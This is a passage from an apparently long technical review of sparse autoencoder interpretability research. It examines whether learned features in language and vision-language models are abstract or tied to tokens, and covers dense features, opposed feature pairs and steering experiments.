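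The pictures suggest that these features cover a broader idea than their labels describe. A hidden camera and a software backdoor both give someone secret access, though they are different things. A description such as "secret access by a concealed device" might fit better, but nobody has tested it against alternatives on a systematic set of images.

The output test supports both features. With the unsafe-code feature at five times its maximum, the model wrote a C program that reserved one byte too few for a piece of text, so copying the text would overrun the space, and that failed to release the memory afterwards. Without steering, the model made neither mistake. Raising the backdoor feature made the model write code that opened a network port and passed on the user's input. A feature for the word "backdoor" could also have produced the code's variable names, such as `socket_backdoor`,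 but the open port is an actual backdoor.

The researchers found the unsafe-code feature by training a classifier on examples of secure and vulnerable code and looking for features that told the two apart. Its response to vulnerable code is therefore partly a result of how they selected it, but its responses to discussions and pictures are independent evidence. The same dictionary also has a much narrower feature that responds to the word "vulnerability" when the subject is security, so a single dictionary can contain features for both an idea and a word used to discuss it.

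### Shared and separate features in vision-language models

Later researchers trained SAEs on models built to connect images with text. The best known is CLIP, which has one network for images and another for text. Its training brings the vector for an image close to the vector for its caption, so a search for "a dog on a beach" finds matching photographs.

Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on CLIP's image network in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*. They scored how focused a feature is by how similar the images that activate it are to one another, giving more weight to images that activate it strongly. When crowdworkers on Mechanical Turk judged which of two sets of images was more focused, their choice matched the score in 79% of cases. Even when the SAE had no more units than the original layer, about 90% of its features scored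 higher than the layer's own neurons.

But a focused feature needn't be abstract. The highest scores went to features whose images look very much alike, such as one for close-up pictures of koalas. A feature active on both hidden cameras and jewellery with a concealed USB drive would probably score lower. The SAEs also received only images, so the scores can't show whether any feature would respond to text.

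Steering experiments connect images and text. LLaVA passes the output of CLIP's image network to a language model, which writes the answer. Pach and colleagues gave LLaVA a blank white image and asked for a short love poem. As they increased the activation of a pencil feature in the image network, the poem's subject changed from love to pencils. Lowering features for knives and laptops made the model leave those objects out of its descriptions of photographs. The features thus carry content that the language model can put into words, though the effect goes only from image to text.

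Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces*, tested directly whether features are shared. They trained SAEs on vectors for both images and captions from four models, including CLIP. For each feature they computed a modality score, where modality means the medium of the input:

$$\text{modality score}_i = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{image}}[f_i]}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{image}}[f_i] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{text}}[f_i]} .$$

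The score compares a feature's average activation on images with its average on text. It is 1 for a feature active only on images, 0 for one active only on text, and 0.5 for one equally active on both. In all four models, most features scored close to 0 or 1, and almost all of the total activation came from features that respond to only images or only text.

The SAE itself may cause some of this separation, so the result may be weaker evidence against abstraction than it looks. Papadimitriou and colleagues also checked how well each feature's direction distinguishes images from text. Many directions did little better than chance, even though the features were active on only one of the two. They suggest this happens because the SAE keeps only the highest-scoring features for each input. Suppose a surfboard adds 1.0 to a feature's score in both a photograph and a caption, being an image adds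 another 0.1, and the SAE keeps only scores above 1.05. The feature will be active on photographs of surfboards and never on captions about them, although nearly all of its score comes from the surfboard.

Dhimoïla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision-Language Embeddings*, changed the training to counteract such separation. They assumed that a concept common to images and text should have the same average squared activation in both. To encourage this, they added a term to the SAE's loss that rewards similar feature activations for an image and its caption:

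$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{SAE}} - \beta\,\frac{1}{b}\sum_{j=1}^{b}\cos\!\big(f(x_j^{\text{image}}),\, f(x_j^{\text{text}})\big).$$

Here $b$ is the number of image–caption pairs in a batch, and the cosine is largest when the same features are active in the same proportions. The weight $\beta$ was only about 0.0001. Reconstruction quality hardly changed, but most features in the new dictionaries responded to both images and captions, typically to colours, objects or actions. The features that responded to only one medium included a feature for badly cropped images.

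Dhimoïla and colleagues used artificial data with known features to test whether a training term that rewards shared features would produce them even when none existed. The new term made little difference when the data had no truly shared features. When the data did have them, the ordinary SAE often replaced them with separate features for each medium. On a measure of how well the learned activations matched the true ones, where 1 is perfect, the ordinary SAE scored 0.29 and the SAE trained with the new term scored 0.52. The new term therefore made the SAE better at finding shared features, but still far from reliable. The term's weight has to stay small, because above about 0.001 the SAE satisfied the term with features that were active on every input.

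In the real models, the researchers compared how much shared features and single-medium features contributed to the match between images and captions. In CLIP, the ratio of shared to single-medium contributions rose from 0.33 with the ordinary SAE to 4.2 with the modified one. It rose less in the five other models, by factors of 1.6 to 3.9. Even without the new term, the ratio in CLIP varied with the SAE's design, from 0.33 to 1.98 across five standard designs.

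Standard SAEs on these models mostly find features specific to one medium, but this is weak evidence that the models represent images and text separately. The results may also not apply to Claude 3 Sonnet. CLIP's training explicitly matches images to captions, whereas a model that generates text has to relate the two to answer questions. Dhimoïla and colleagues leave open whether their findings extend to generative models. Templeton and colleagues trained their dictionaries without images or a term that rewards sharing, so the shared features they found can't be a product of the SAE's training. However, they didn't count these features.

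### How the examples were chosen

The main objection to the Claude 3 Sonnet results is that the researchers picked the features by hand. In a dictionary with millions of features, a determined search could find a few impressive ones even if nearly all the others responded to single words. Templeton and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the Golden Gate Bridge feature and three others for their clear meanings, and write that these are "not intended to be a representative example of all features".

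When the researchers searched for features, the ones most active on a prompt were often related to syntax, punctuation or specific words, so they had to filter these out with further prompts. On the word "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge", the most active feature was the one for the bridge itself. Of the next four, one responds to the word "bridge" in several languages, one to words in phrases involving "Golden Gate", one to "Bridge" in the names of particular bridges, and one to the names of landmarks.

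In another prompt, John says that he wants to be alone, and the text ends with "John feels", which the model completed with "sad". A feature for sadness was active on "John feels", although the prompt contains no word for sadness, and it had one of the two largest effects on the answer. But two of the three most active features, excluding those for the start of the text, responded to "be" in phrases like "want to be" and to the word "alone". For some other prompts, the features with the largest effects mainly represented the input or the upcoming output, with no interesting step in between.

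Templeton and colleagues examined random samples of 100 features and 100 neurons. Using written descriptions, a language model predicted the features' activations better than the neurons'. This is evidence that interpretability isn't limited to the features chosen as examples. It doesn't show that the features are abstract, since a feature for the word "alone" is also easy to describe.

Hand-picking features matters less if the claim is only that abstract features exist. One well-tested counterexample is enough to refute the view that SAEs can recover only token statistics. The tests have to come after the feature is selected, because among millions of features some will fit any short list of prompts by chance. The researchers noticed the code-error feature on one misspelt variable and then tested it on other programming languages, English prose and different errors. A feature that fit the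 first example by chance would have been unlikely to pass these tests.

The same evidence can't show how common such features are, or how reliably any one of them covers its concept. Templeton and colleagues don't claim that the code-error feature responds to every error, and they suspect that many other features represent particular kinds of error. Their search also suggests that features this general are uncommon, at least for code. Features for basic Python syntax also responded to similar languages such as Java, but not to distant ones such as Haskell. The code-error feature was the only concrete example they had found of a feature that spans very different programming languages.

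## Features tied to single tokens and short phrases

Researchers looking for abstract features in Claude 3 Sonnet had to filter out many others that responded to particular words, such as "alone" or "Bridge". Such features appear in every model discussed below. The distribution of phrases in ordinary text and the way SAEs are trained together help explain why.

### Why common phrases attract features

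In *Tokenized SAEs*, Dooms and Wilhelm (2025) propose an explanation that starts from how unevenly phrases occur. A few short phrases make up much of any collection of text, whereas a particular pattern linking distant words may occur only a few times. In OpenWebText, a large collection of web pages, they found that many short phrases are more than a million times as common as an arbitrary combination of tokens.

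Frequency matters partly because the activation vector at a token such as "the" stays fairly close to what the last few tokens produce by themselves. Thousands of occurrences of "of the" therefore produce similar vectors, which a single feature can help to reconstruct. Dooms and Wilhelm tested this closeness in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, by shortening texts to their final tokens and comparing the resulting vectors with the originals. Three tokens generally gave an adequate approximation at every layer.

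They also compared the vector at the end of each of 38,000 prompts with the vectors that single tokens produce on their own. In every model and layer tested, the closest match was the prompt's own last token more than 20% of the time, ignoring differences in capitals and spacing. This held even for Gemma 2B, which has a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens.

This may be compatible with the finding of Lubana and colleagues that preceding context accounts for up to 80% of the variance in activation vectors. Texts repeat common words, and the vector for "the" probably resembles the vectors for earlier occurrences of "the", so a measure based on the preceding vectors counts some of the token's own contribution as context.

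A feature's value during SAE training depends on how much error it removes at each occurrence and how often it occurs. Suppose a million tokens of text contain "of the" 5,000 times and a certain long-range pattern ten times. A feature that reduces the squared error by 2 at each "of the" removes 10,000 units of error. A feature that reduces it by 20 at each instance of the long-range pattern removes only 200, so the phrase feature is 50 times as valuable. This argument applies less to broad topics, because a topic such as monetary policy can be present at hundreds of tokens in one article.

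Two observations in GPT-2 small fit the explanation. The SAEs reconstructed the vectors of common tokens more accurately, and with fewer features, than those of rare tokens. The most common tokens also had their own features, while less common tokens shared a feature with others of similar meaning. Dooms and Wilhelm still present the role of frequency as a hypothesis. Training an SAE on text with more even phrase frequencies would test it directly, but they instead added a lookup table that supplies a typical vector for each token. This left far fewer features tied to single tokens.

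### Counts in GPT-2 small

Dooms and Wilhelm studied SAEs with 24,576 features at each layer. They estimate that 35–45% of the features reconstruct common single tokens and that almost 70% reconstruct common token pairs. The two groups overlap, since common pairs consist mostly of common tokens.

Dooms and Wilhelm examined layer 8 of the model's 12 layers in more detail, by trying to predict which tokens would activate each feature. They found that 76% of the features responded to at least one token presented on its own. The prediction matched the token that activated the feature most for 39% of these (about 30% of all features at this layer), and it matched at least one activating token for 66% (about 50% of all features). A minority of features did not respond to any of the 212,000 most common phrases of up to six tokens, and Dooms and Wilhelm found more interesting semantic behaviour among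 these.

The 76% is not a count of token-level features, because a feature that a token activates without any context may also respond to texts that don't contain that token. A monetary-policy feature, for instance, would probably activate on the word "monetary" alone and on a paragraph about central banks that never uses it.

Dooms and Wilhelm also labelled the first 21 features at layer 8 by hand. Nine responded to a single token, such as "told" or "example". Five responded to a set of related tokens, in one case with some influence from context, and four responded mainly to pairs, including one for whatever follows "sorry" or "apologize". The features that respond to sets show that the distinction between tokens and concepts isn't sharp. One responds to "solved", "addressed" and "resolved", so the current token predicts its activation, but it also captures a meaning the three words share.

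Increasing the dictionary size doesn't necessarily reduce the share of features tied to particular tokens. When Dooms and Wilhelm compared SAEs of different sizes at layer 8 of GPT-2, the smallest couldn't fit features that respond to only one or a few tokens. Features in medium-sized dictionaries each represented several tokens, and those in the largest represented specific tokens. GPT-2's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so only a large dictionary can have separate features for many of them.

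These counts come from GPT-2 small, an old and very small model that OpenAI released in 2019 with 124 million parameters. The SAEs were also small, each with less than a thousandth as many features as the largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet. The mechanism should also work in larger models, since vectors in Gemma 2B stayed close to those of their last tokens, but the percentages could be quite different.

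### How the definition changes the count

Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, report a far lower figure for GPT-2 small, using SAEs from the same public family. They looked at the 20 tokens that activated each feature most and set three requirements for a single-token feature:

- The second-highest activation is at least 30% below the highest.
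- At least 60% of the 20 entries are forms of the same word.
- The top token is a complete word and not a fragment.

Only 364 features across all 12 layers met these requirements. Of these, 331 were in layer 0, the earliest, and one was in layer 8. Cho and colleagues give the prevalence as 1.48%, but they divide the total for all layers by the number of features in a single layer. The 364 features make up about 0.12% of the 294,912 features in all layers.

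Most of the difference between the two studies comes from their definitions. A feature that responds about equally to "follow" and "follows" fails the first requirement, though it is plainly tied to one word. Features for pairs of words or sets of related words mostly fail too. Dropping only the requirement of a complete word raises the count from 364 to 4,227. The strict definition therefore misses many token-level features, while the broader counts by Dooms and Wilhelm probably include some features that also depend on context.

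The strict count can be compared across models of different sizes. It is 1.48% for GPT-2 small, and Cho and colleagues found 0.47% in Gemma-2-2B and 0.14% in Gemma-2-9B. The two Gemma models share a tokenizer and have SAEs of the same width, so the decline between them is the clearest evidence that model size affects the count. But this is only one pair of models, and another group's SAEs for two 8-billion-parameter models contained almost no such features.

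### One word in many contexts

In the one-layer model that Bricken and colleagues studied, very small dictionaries contained many features that seemed to be active on every instance of one token, such as the "P" at the start of words like "Pattern". This was puzzling because the model doesn't need its MLP to produce an effect that depends only on the current token. In larger dictionaries, the single "P" feature was replaced by many, each active on "P" in a different context and with a different effect on the output. The small dictionary had merged these features, so a single-token feature can be a rough summary of several token-in-context features.

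The feature for "the" in mathematical prose, described earlier, comes from a dictionary with 512 features. A dictionary with 16,384 features had more specific versions, including one for machine learning that made "dataset" and "classifier" more likely as the next word. The version for abstract algebra did the same for "quotient" and "subgroup", and the version for theories of gravitation did so for "Lagrangian" and "spacetime".

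A researcher can tell the subject of the text from which of these features is active. The dictionary therefore contains abstract information about the topic, but that information is split among features that are each tied to a common word. To follow a topic through a whole passage, a researcher would have to combine many of these features.

A description based on the current token can also miss what a feature does. The general mathematical feature is most active on "the", but it also responds to "this" and to adjectives such as "special", which can come before noun phrases too. It may be better described as predicting a noun phrase in mathematical text. In a one-layer model, an MLP feature acts directly on the next-token prediction, so a feature that combines word and topic is especially useful. Deeper models have later layers that could combine separate word and topic features.

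Token-in-context features may also explain which words get a feature of their own. Cho and colleagues found that in layer 0 of GPT-2 small, the thousand most common tokens accounted for only 5.7% of single-token features, while tokens ranked from 1,000 to 10,000 accounted for 66.5%. Frequency alone would not predict this, since the most common words should then dominate. They suggest that the model can handle very common words with features that depend on context, while moderately common words are frequent enough to get a feature but have less need for several.

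### Distinctions that matter little for the output

An SAE may separate contexts because the model uses the difference or merely because doing so improves the reconstruction. To compare these explanations, Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) changed the SAE's training objective in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*. They inserted the SAE's output into GPT-2 small, ran the remaining layers, and penalised any difference between the resulting predictions and the model's usual ones. In the version most relevant here, they also penalised reconstruction errors in later layers, so that the model would reach its predictions in roughly the usual way.

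The standard SAE at layer 6 had a large group of features for "by". Separate features responded to "led by", "stop by", "killed by", "Posted by" and "Directed by", and another covered expressions such as "step-by-step". In the SAE trained on the model's output, the corresponding features responded to "by" or "from" in a broad range of contexts. The two SAEs differed in a similar way for "at", where the standard SAE had a feature for phrases such as "announced at".

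Braun and colleagues found these examples by inspecting regions of a two-dimensional map of the features by eye, and they describe the result as a possible sign of less feature splitting. Their measurements of the whole dictionary also support this. The standard SAE used about 69 features per token and 26,000 features overall, while the SAE trained on output used 37 per token and 15,000 overall. The second SAE also preserved the model's predictions slightly better.

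Some of the fine distinctions in a standard dictionary therefore seem to matter more for reconstructing the vector than for predicting the next token. Training on output produced features for "by" that covered more contexts, but they were still tied to one or two words and so weren't abstract.

### Token entropy and token concentration

Sorting features by hand is slow, so researchers also measure how widely a feature's activation spreads over different tokens. For each token, they add up the feature's activation wherever the token occurs in a sample, then divide by the feature's total activation to get the token's share. Token entropy is the entropy of these shares, calculated with the same formula that Andrylie and colleagues used for languages, so it is zero if all the activation falls on one token. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*,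 Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) calculated it from the passages that activate each feature most strongly. Ma and colleagues used a normalised version along with a token concentration ratio, the share of a feature's activation that falls on its 30 most activating tokens.

The following table applies both measures to four invented features.

| Feature | Distribution of its activation | Token entropy | Share on top 30 tokens |
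|---|---|---|---|
| "rate" in texts about monetary policy | All on "rate" | 0 | 100% |
| "rate" in any text | 90% on "rate", 10% on "rates" | 0.33 | 100% |
| Monetary policy | Equally over 120 tokens | 4.79 | 25% |
| Arabic script | Equally over 600 tokens | 6.40 | 5% |

For the second feature, the entropy is −(0.9 × ln 0.9 + 0.1 × ln 0.1), or about 0.33. For the third, it is ln 120.

The table also shows why neither measure tests abstractness. The first feature depends on the subject of the text but has the lowest possible entropy, while the surface-level feature for Arabic script has the highest. Heap and colleagues observed high entropy even when they replaced each input token's vector with fresh random noise, and the resulting features were hard to describe. Low entropy is good evidence that a feature is tied to particular tokens, but high entropy can have several causes.

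### How token dependence changes with depth

Heap and colleagues measured token entropy in Pythia, a family of open models, at sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Entropy increased from the early layers to the late ones in the trained models, but not in versions with random weights, where it tended to be lower and features stayed closely tied to one or a few tokens.

Examples from the largest Pythia model show that short phrases can remain important well past the first layer. A feature in layer 0 was active on the word "Security". A feature in layer 8 had a much broader automatic description, mentioning economic concepts, business and growth. But all three passages listed for it contain the phrase "Economic Development", and the feature was active on "Development" in each. The passages therefore fit a feature for that phrase just as well as one for the broader subject.

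Features in a later layer of GPT-2 small also depend less on nearby tokens. Dooms and Wilhelm took the text that activated each feature most, cut it down to its last token, then restored earlier tokens until the feature became active. Short fragments were enough at layer 5, but some features at layer 10 needed more context.

In Gemma-3-4B, by contrast, features in both early and late layers were more closely tied to particular tokens than those in middle layers. Ma and colleagues measured features on mathematics problems with worked solutions and found that middle layers had the highest normalised entropy and the lowest concentration. They report similar trends in the other models they studied, which did not include Pythia.

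In all the studies, features become less tied to tokens between the early and middle layers, but the results for the late layers differ. The Gemma 3 pattern is closer to the multilingual results described earlier, where the overlap between translations was also highest around the middle of the model.

Differences in method may explain part of the disagreement. Heap and colleagues used only the passages that activated each feature most strongly, drawn from general web text. Mathematical solutions repeat a narrower range of words and symbols, which could affect the two measures differently at different depths in the model. Running both measures on the same models and texts would help separate these explanations.

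Both measures also use only the token on which a feature is active, so they could miss dependence on output tokens in late layers. For example, a late feature that raises the probability of "denominator" could be active on "the", "a", "common" and many other words that come before it. The feature would then have high entropy even though it is tied to a single output word. The rise in Pythia's late layers may therefore overstate how abstract those features are.

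### Whether the model depends on single-token features

Cho and colleagues tested whether models use their single-token features by removing such features from six models and checking how the output changed. They chose only features whose decoder direction matched one token's input embedding much better than any other token's.

In one experiment, researchers subtracted a single-token feature's contribution from the residual stream wherever the feature was active, then ran the rest of the model. They measured how much this changed the logit of the feature's token, which is the score the model converts into the probability that the token comes next. For comparison, they removed random features of similar strength. Removing single-token features lowered the logit significantly more than removing random ones in 178 of 208 tests, each covering one layer of one model with one family of SAEs.

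The average effect was often small. With one family of SAEs, removing a feature lowered its token's logit by an average of 0.02 in the first quarter of Gemma-2-2B's layers and 0.26 in the last quarter. A drop of 0.26 reduces the token's odds by about 23%. The effect also varied by kind of token. Removing a feature changed the logit by more than 0.1 for 58% of features for numbers, 38% of features for function words such as "the", and 13% of features for ordinary nouns.

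Removing early features had little effect on the final score of their own token, but it disturbed later layers 4 to 16 times as much as removing late features did, across the four combinations of model and SAE compared. This makes sense if later layers use information about the current word for many purposes besides predicting the same word again.

The test also inherently favors late features. GPT-2 and Gemma use the same vectors to represent input tokens and to score output tokens. A feature whose direction matches the vector for "Manhattan" will therefore tend to raise the score of "Manhattan", and removing the feature will tend to lower it. To address this, Cho and colleagues compared some of the features with others whose directions matched token vectors equally well. The effect remained significant in eight of the nine cases they checked, so the choice of features is unlikely to explain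 the whole effect.

A lower score for the feature's own word doesn't necessarily make the model's predictions worse, because the same word rarely comes next. For example, "Manhattan" is rarely followed by another "Manhattan". The experiment shows that single-token features affect the output, but the loss in accuracy on ordinary text would better measure how much the model depends on them.

The results also varied with the SAE. When the researchers removed the feature and read a prediction directly from the same layer, 96–98% of tokens stayed within roughly twice their previous rank with the LlamaScope family of SAEs, compared with 62–71% with most of the others. With LlamaScope, the remaining activity still carried most of the information about the word. A single-token feature can therefore represent its word accurately even when other parts of the activation vector also represent it.

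### Features that serve a task whatever the words

Some features that are not tied to tokens also have clear effects on the output. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, looked for features in Gemma-2-2B that support an operation on whatever words the prompt contains. In one task, the prompt was a list of random words in which a sequence appeared twice, and the model had to copy the word that had followed the sequence the first time. In another, the model had to learn from the prompt which random words went with which label.

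The researchers kept only features that were active at the end of at least 90% of the prompts in a task, and they required this to hold across different groups of prompts. Between 4 and 78 features qualified, depending on the task and the SAE. The researchers then removed each set of features on prompts the model had originally answered correctly. The table gives the results for a TopK SAE.

| Task | Features removed | Accuracy afterwards | Accuracy after removing similar features |
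|---|---|---|---|
| Copying a word from a repeated sequence | 5 | 65.1% | 95.7% |
| Finding the label for a set of words | 9 | 18.4% | 93.6% |

Because the words were random, features for particular words could not have met the 90% requirement. The selected features must respond to something else the prompts share, and the model clearly relies on them. But what they respond to may not be the operation itself. The selection didn't require the features to be inactive on other text, so some may be active almost everywhere. The effect also depended on the SAE. With a ReLU design, removing five features in the copying task lowered accuracy only to 95.7%.

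Hoang and colleagues also found that removing a feature rarely had the same effect on the output across contexts. Averaging the change in a single token's score, as Cho and colleagues did, can therefore miss much of what a feature does.

### Tokens as part of what a model represents

Language models need exact information about words and spelling to copy an unfamiliar name, continue a quotation or choose between "a" and "an", so a dictionary with no features for tokens would be incomplete. Dooms and Wilhelm call features that merely reconstruct tokens uninteresting, which is reasonable for someone looking for concepts, because the current token is already visible in the text.

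A small dictionary is also likely to have a large share of token-level features, whatever else the model represents, because the vocabulary is so large. GPT-2's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so an SAE with 24,576 features couldn't give each token its own feature even if it represented nothing else. In a dictionary with 12 million working features, one feature for each of 50,000 tokens would take up only 0.4%. The high counts in GPT-2 small are therefore weak evidence that the model lacks abstract concepts.

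This defence works better for single-token features than for the many variants of "the" and "by". A model has to represent the word "by", but that alone doesn't explain why a dictionary needs separate features for "led by" and "killed by". Some of these variants do predict different continuations, such as the mathematical features for "the". Others seem to exist mainly because they help the SAE reconstruct common phrases. This would explain why the SAE that Braun and colleagues trained on the model's output preserved the model's predictions with far fewer features.

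## Features that are active on a large share of tokens

A dense feature is active on a large share of tokens, usually defined as more than 10%. Dense features are puzzling because SAE training assumes that each concept is absent most of the time, and no ordinary subject comes up at every fifth word in a general collection of text. They are also hard to describe, because the passages that activate a dense feature often seem to have little in common.

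Dense features make up a tiny part of a dictionary. Rajamanoharan and colleagues put them at less than 0.06% of a JumpReLU dictionary with about 131,000 features, or fewer than 80. But each one contributes to many reconstructions. If 80 features were each active on 20% of tokens, an average of 16 of them would be active on each token.

Dense features may be artefacts that SAE training produces because they reduce reconstruction error, whether or not they correspond to anything in the model. Alternatively, they may represent quantities that matter at nearly every token, such as the length of the current sentence so far.

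### Why a sparsity penalty permits them

In a 2025 research update from Google DeepMind, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues explain why the usual penalty does little to prevent dense features. The L0 is the sum of the features' activation frequencies, so it depends on the average frequency and not on how the frequencies are spread. One feature active on 50% of tokens adds 0.5 to the L0, and so do 50 features active on 1% each. The researchers added a term that grows with the square of the frequency. In simplified form, with $p_i$ for the frequency of feature $i$, the new penalty is

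$$\lambda \sum_i p_i\left(1 + \frac{p_i}{p_0}\right).$$

The constant $p_0$ sets the frequency at which the extra term becomes important. With $p_0 = 0.1$, the penalty is 3λ for the single frequent feature and 0.55λ for the 50 rare ones together.

Researchers trained dictionaries of about 131,000 features on layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. The new penalty removed most dense features but made reconstruction slightly worse. Automated interpretability scores tended to improve when the researchers weighted each feature by how often it was active.

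An SAE can therefore do without dense features, but that doesn't make them meaningless. Smith and colleagues suggest that the penalty may only split each dense feature into several rarer ones that are just as hard to interpret. If the model does encode a quantity at every token, forcing the SAE to represent it with rare features would make the dictionary less faithful to the model.

### Evidence that dense features come from the model

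In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* ("latent" is another name for an SAE feature), Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) tested directly whether dense features are artefacts. They mainly studied Gemma 2 2B with Gemma Scope, a public set of JumpReLU SAEs, using dictionaries of 16,384 features and counting a feature as dense if it was active on more than 10% of tokens. They also trained their own TopK SAEs.

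Their main experiment used layer 25, the model's last. They identified the dense features of one SAE, removed those features' directions from the activation vectors, and trained a new SAE on what remained. If the training procedure produced dense features from any data, the new SAE should have had them too, but it learned almost none. Removing the directions of an equal number of ordinary features did not have this effect. The result was the same with 32,768 features. The number of dense features settled within about the first 100,000 training steps, so longer training didn't remove them.

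The experiment ties dense features to particular directions in the model's activity, but it doesn't show that the model uses those directions or that each dense feature represents one meaningful quantity. An earlier workshop paper by Sun and others, *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, found that SAEs trained from different random starting points had dense features that covered the same space, but the individual features differed. When several quantities are present at almost every token, sparsity does little to make the SAE represent them separately. For example, two features that each mix position in the sentence with position in the paragraph could reconstruct the vectors as well as two features that each represent only one of those positions.

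Too strict a limit on the number of active features can also cause an SAE to blend them. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) built artificial data from 50 known features, of which 11 were active on average, and trained an SAE that could use only five at a time. The SAE blended features that tended to occur together, and it distorted the most frequent ones most. Under the same limit, the blended dictionary had a squared error of 2.73, against 4.88 for the true features, so training to reduce error led to the wrong features. They argue that most SAEs in common use allow too few active features (too low an L0). Both sides of the dispute may therefore be partly right, because the dense directions as a group come from the model, but an individual dense feature may be a mixture created by training.

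### Opposed pairs

Most dense features have a partner that points in nearly the opposite direction. Sun and colleagues measured this with the score

$$s_i = \max_{j \neq i}\; \cos(e_i, e_j)\,\cos(d_i, d_j),$$

where $e_i$ is the feature's row of encoder weights and $d_i$ its decoder direction. If both cosines are close to −1, their product is close to 1. Two nearly identical features would also score close to 1, but the researchers found no such duplicates. Most features active on more than 30% of tokens scored above 0.9. The pattern also appeared in GPT-2 small and in TopK SAEs.

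Some SAEs learn pairs of opposed features because their activations can't be negative. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) derives when this happens under a weak sparsity penalty. A variable that is active less than half the time gets one feature, and one that is active more often gets an opposed pair.

Suppose a variable takes the values 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 equally often. A single feature for it would be active on 80% of tokens, with an average activation of 2. But the SAE adds the decoder's bias to every reconstruction, so the bias can supply a constant 2. One feature then adds 1 or 2 when the variable is above 2, and another with the opposite direction subtracts 1 or 2 when it is below 2. Each is active on 40% of tokens, and their total activation averages only 1.2, which lowers the penalty. For a variable that is zero on most tokens, the same change would raise the total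 activation.

An opposed pair is therefore often one quantity that the SAE has split into two features. *AbsTopK* (2025) proposes an SAE that keeps the activations with the largest absolute values, positive or negative, so that a single feature can cover a contrast such as positive and negative sentiment. Dense pairs disappear in such SAEs, according to *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*. *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) pursues the same aim with a different activation function. These designs support the view that the quantity is real but its division into two features is an artefact.

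### Six classes of dense feature

Sun and colleagues also used automatic tests to sort the dense features into six classes by what they represent. The table gives the cut-offs.

| Class | Test | Layers (0 to 25) |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Rank correlation stronger than 0.4 with the distance from the last full stop, the last line break or the start of the text | Sentence and paragraph position mostly before layer 10; position in the whole text throughout |
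| Meaningful-word | Part of speech predicts activation with a score above 0.75, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect | Early |
| Context-binding | More than 75% of changes under steering go in the intended direction | Middle |
| Principal-component | Cosine above 0.75 with the direction in which activation vectors vary most | Includes layer 12 |
| Nullspace | More than 20% of the encoder weights' length lies in ten directions that barely affect token scores | Last few |
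| Alphabet | At least 90 of the 100 tokens the feature most promotes or suppresses begin with the same character | Last |

Three of the classes are close to surface form. One position feature in layer 5 is active at the beginning of paragraphs but doesn't respond to line breaks that the researchers inserted for formatting, so it tracks the text's structure rather than the line-break character. Position is technically a latent variable, since it isn't written in any token, but articles with the same layout should produce much the same activations whatever their subject.

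Meaningful-word features distinguish nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs from other words. In layer 2, one such feature is active on words that carry much of the content, while its opposite is active on proper nouns and on function words such as "the" and "in". This distinction is grammatical and gives little information about the text's topic.

Alphabet features concern the spelling of the next token. One in layer 25 is active on 15% of tokens, and 97 of the 100 tokens it affects most begin with "m". Alphabet features made up 21 of that layer's dense features, or about a fifth.

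Nullspace features can affect the model's confidence, but they represent neither concepts nor surface patterns in the text. The model's last step converts its final vector into a score for every token, and these features lie along directions that hardly affect the scores directly. They affect confidence because the model first rescales the vector according to its length. If the part that determines the scores has length 3 and the part in the nullspace has length 4, the whole vector has length 5, and rescaling leaves the first part at 3/5 of the size it would have alone. The scores move closer together, so the prediction becomes less certain.

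Sun and colleagues found one pair of features in layer 25 whose activation closely followed the entropy of the model's predictions, a measure of their uncertainty. Removing the pair lowered the entropy, and the effect shrank when they held the rescaling fixed. Nullspace features made up about 40% of the dense features in this layer, but removing some of the other nullspace features barely changed the entropy.

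The principal-component class is the least informative. The researchers could not readily interpret its features, so knowing that a feature belongs to the class tells readers its direction but not what it represents. One pair of features pointing in opposite directions reconstructs most of the direction in which activation vectors vary most, and the pair still appeared in layer 12 when the researchers changed the dictionary size or the L0.

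The dense directions also change with depth. Layers 0 to 4 largely share one set, layers 10 to 22 share another, and the last few layers differ from both. The evidence for abstract content is strongest in the middle layers, as in the multilingual experiments.

### Features that follow the ideas of a passage

Some dense features in the middle layers stay active over long runs of tokens, and activity often switches between the two features in a pair when the main topic changes. One pair in layer 12 separated facts about a casino from a search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. Sun and colleagues suggest that the model uses such a direction to track which idea is current, and that the direction stands for different ideas in different texts. They call this context binding.

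To test the idea, they gave Gemma 2 2B passages of at least 400 tokens and collected the phrases on which each feature of a pair was active. The model then continued each passage, first without steering and then steered towards one feature or the other at twice the activation that feature had reached in the passage. Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, judged which feature's phrases each continuation resembled more, or marked the case as unclear.

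Steering often changed the verdict. For the best pairs, most changes were in the intended direction (76.5% for one pair in layer 12 and 81.5% for one in layer 13), whereas random changes would go the right way about half the time. The researchers then had the continuations compared with phrases that had activated the same features in other passages. For the eleven highest-scoring pairs, the share of unclear verdicts rose from 2–5% to 53–80%.

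One would expect these results if the features have no fixed subject and take their content from the passage, but they would also fit a general property that is hard to name. Suppose a pair represented official as opposed to informal language. It would separate the press conference from other material in one text and something else in the next. Steering would bring back whatever content went with official language in that passage, and phrases from other passages would seem unrelated to a judge comparing topics. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out this kind of explanation.

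Translating a passage would show whether the two features still switch at the same ideas when the wording changes. Reversing the order of two topics could show whether each feature stays with its topic. The published experiments include neither test, so the evidence that these features are abstract comes mainly from steering in one model.

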